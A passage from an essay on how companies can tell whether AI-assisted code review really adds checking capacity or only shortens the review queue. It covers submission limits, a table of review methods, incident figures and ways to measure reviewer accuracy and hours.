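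That depends on knowing which ten are risky. If the team recognises only five of them, the saving drops to about £17,000. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a study that identified this as the main difficulty, based on work with 17 practitioners and a further survey of 43. A reviewer usually knows which colleagues are careful and which parts of the code those colleagues understand, but AI-written code has the same confident style throughout. Today's review tools show what has changed but not which changes are risky.

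Limits on submissions, such as those at STOC and in some open-source projects, relieve reviewers immediately. They can also improve the work if authors respond by sending only their best. But if people get around a limit by putting more into each submission, reviewers will receive the large changes they find hardest to review.

### More checking or just a shorter queue

A company has increased its checking capacity if it can accept more changes with the same hours of human work, without a larger share of them being faulty. Most of these methods can do that, but each can also shorten the queue while the checking gets worse.

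| Method | Adds capacity if | Only shortens the queue if |
|---|---|---|
| AI review | It finds faults that people would have missed or spent time finding | People approve what it approves, and it misses more than they did |
| Tests and proofs | They cover what users need, so people can skip some reading | They repeat the author's misunderstanding |
| Smaller changes | Reviewers find more faults per hour | Nobody checks how the pieces work together |
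| Evidence from authors | Authors fix faults or save reviewers more time than they spend | AI writes explanations that nobody has verified |
| Grading by risk | The grades are accurate | Risky changes pass as routine |
| Submission limits | Authors send better work | Useful work stays out, or submissions get bigger |

Approval times fall in both columns, so the usual measures can't distinguish them. Osmani reports figures from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI use. Merges without review rose by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Faros sells tools in this market, and the unreviewed merges may not have caused the incidents. Still, a company that sees both numbers rise has reason to doubt that its shorter queue is an improvement.

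A firm could test its reviewers by slipping old changes with known faults into the queue and counting how many faults they catch, before and after it adopts a new tool. It has to keep these changes from reaching users. The faults should include some that the tool's makers can't have seen, because a model may catch well-known bugs only because they were in its training data.

The firm could also give a random sample of approved changes to a careful reviewer who doesn't know which route each change took. The sample has to be fairly large. If the reviewer finds no faults in 50 changes, the true fault rate could still be about 6%. After 300 changes with no faults found, the firm could be reasonably confident that the rate was below about 1%, at least for faults the reviewer can see.

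A firm also has to count the hours spent before and after review. If a tool cuts the review of a change from six hours to four, but the author spends an extra hour preparing it and engineers spend another hour and a half on repairs after release, the firm loses half an hour. To find out whether the tool caused the difference, the firm could give it to a random half of its teams and compare them with the rest for several months, long enough for some of the missed faults to appear.
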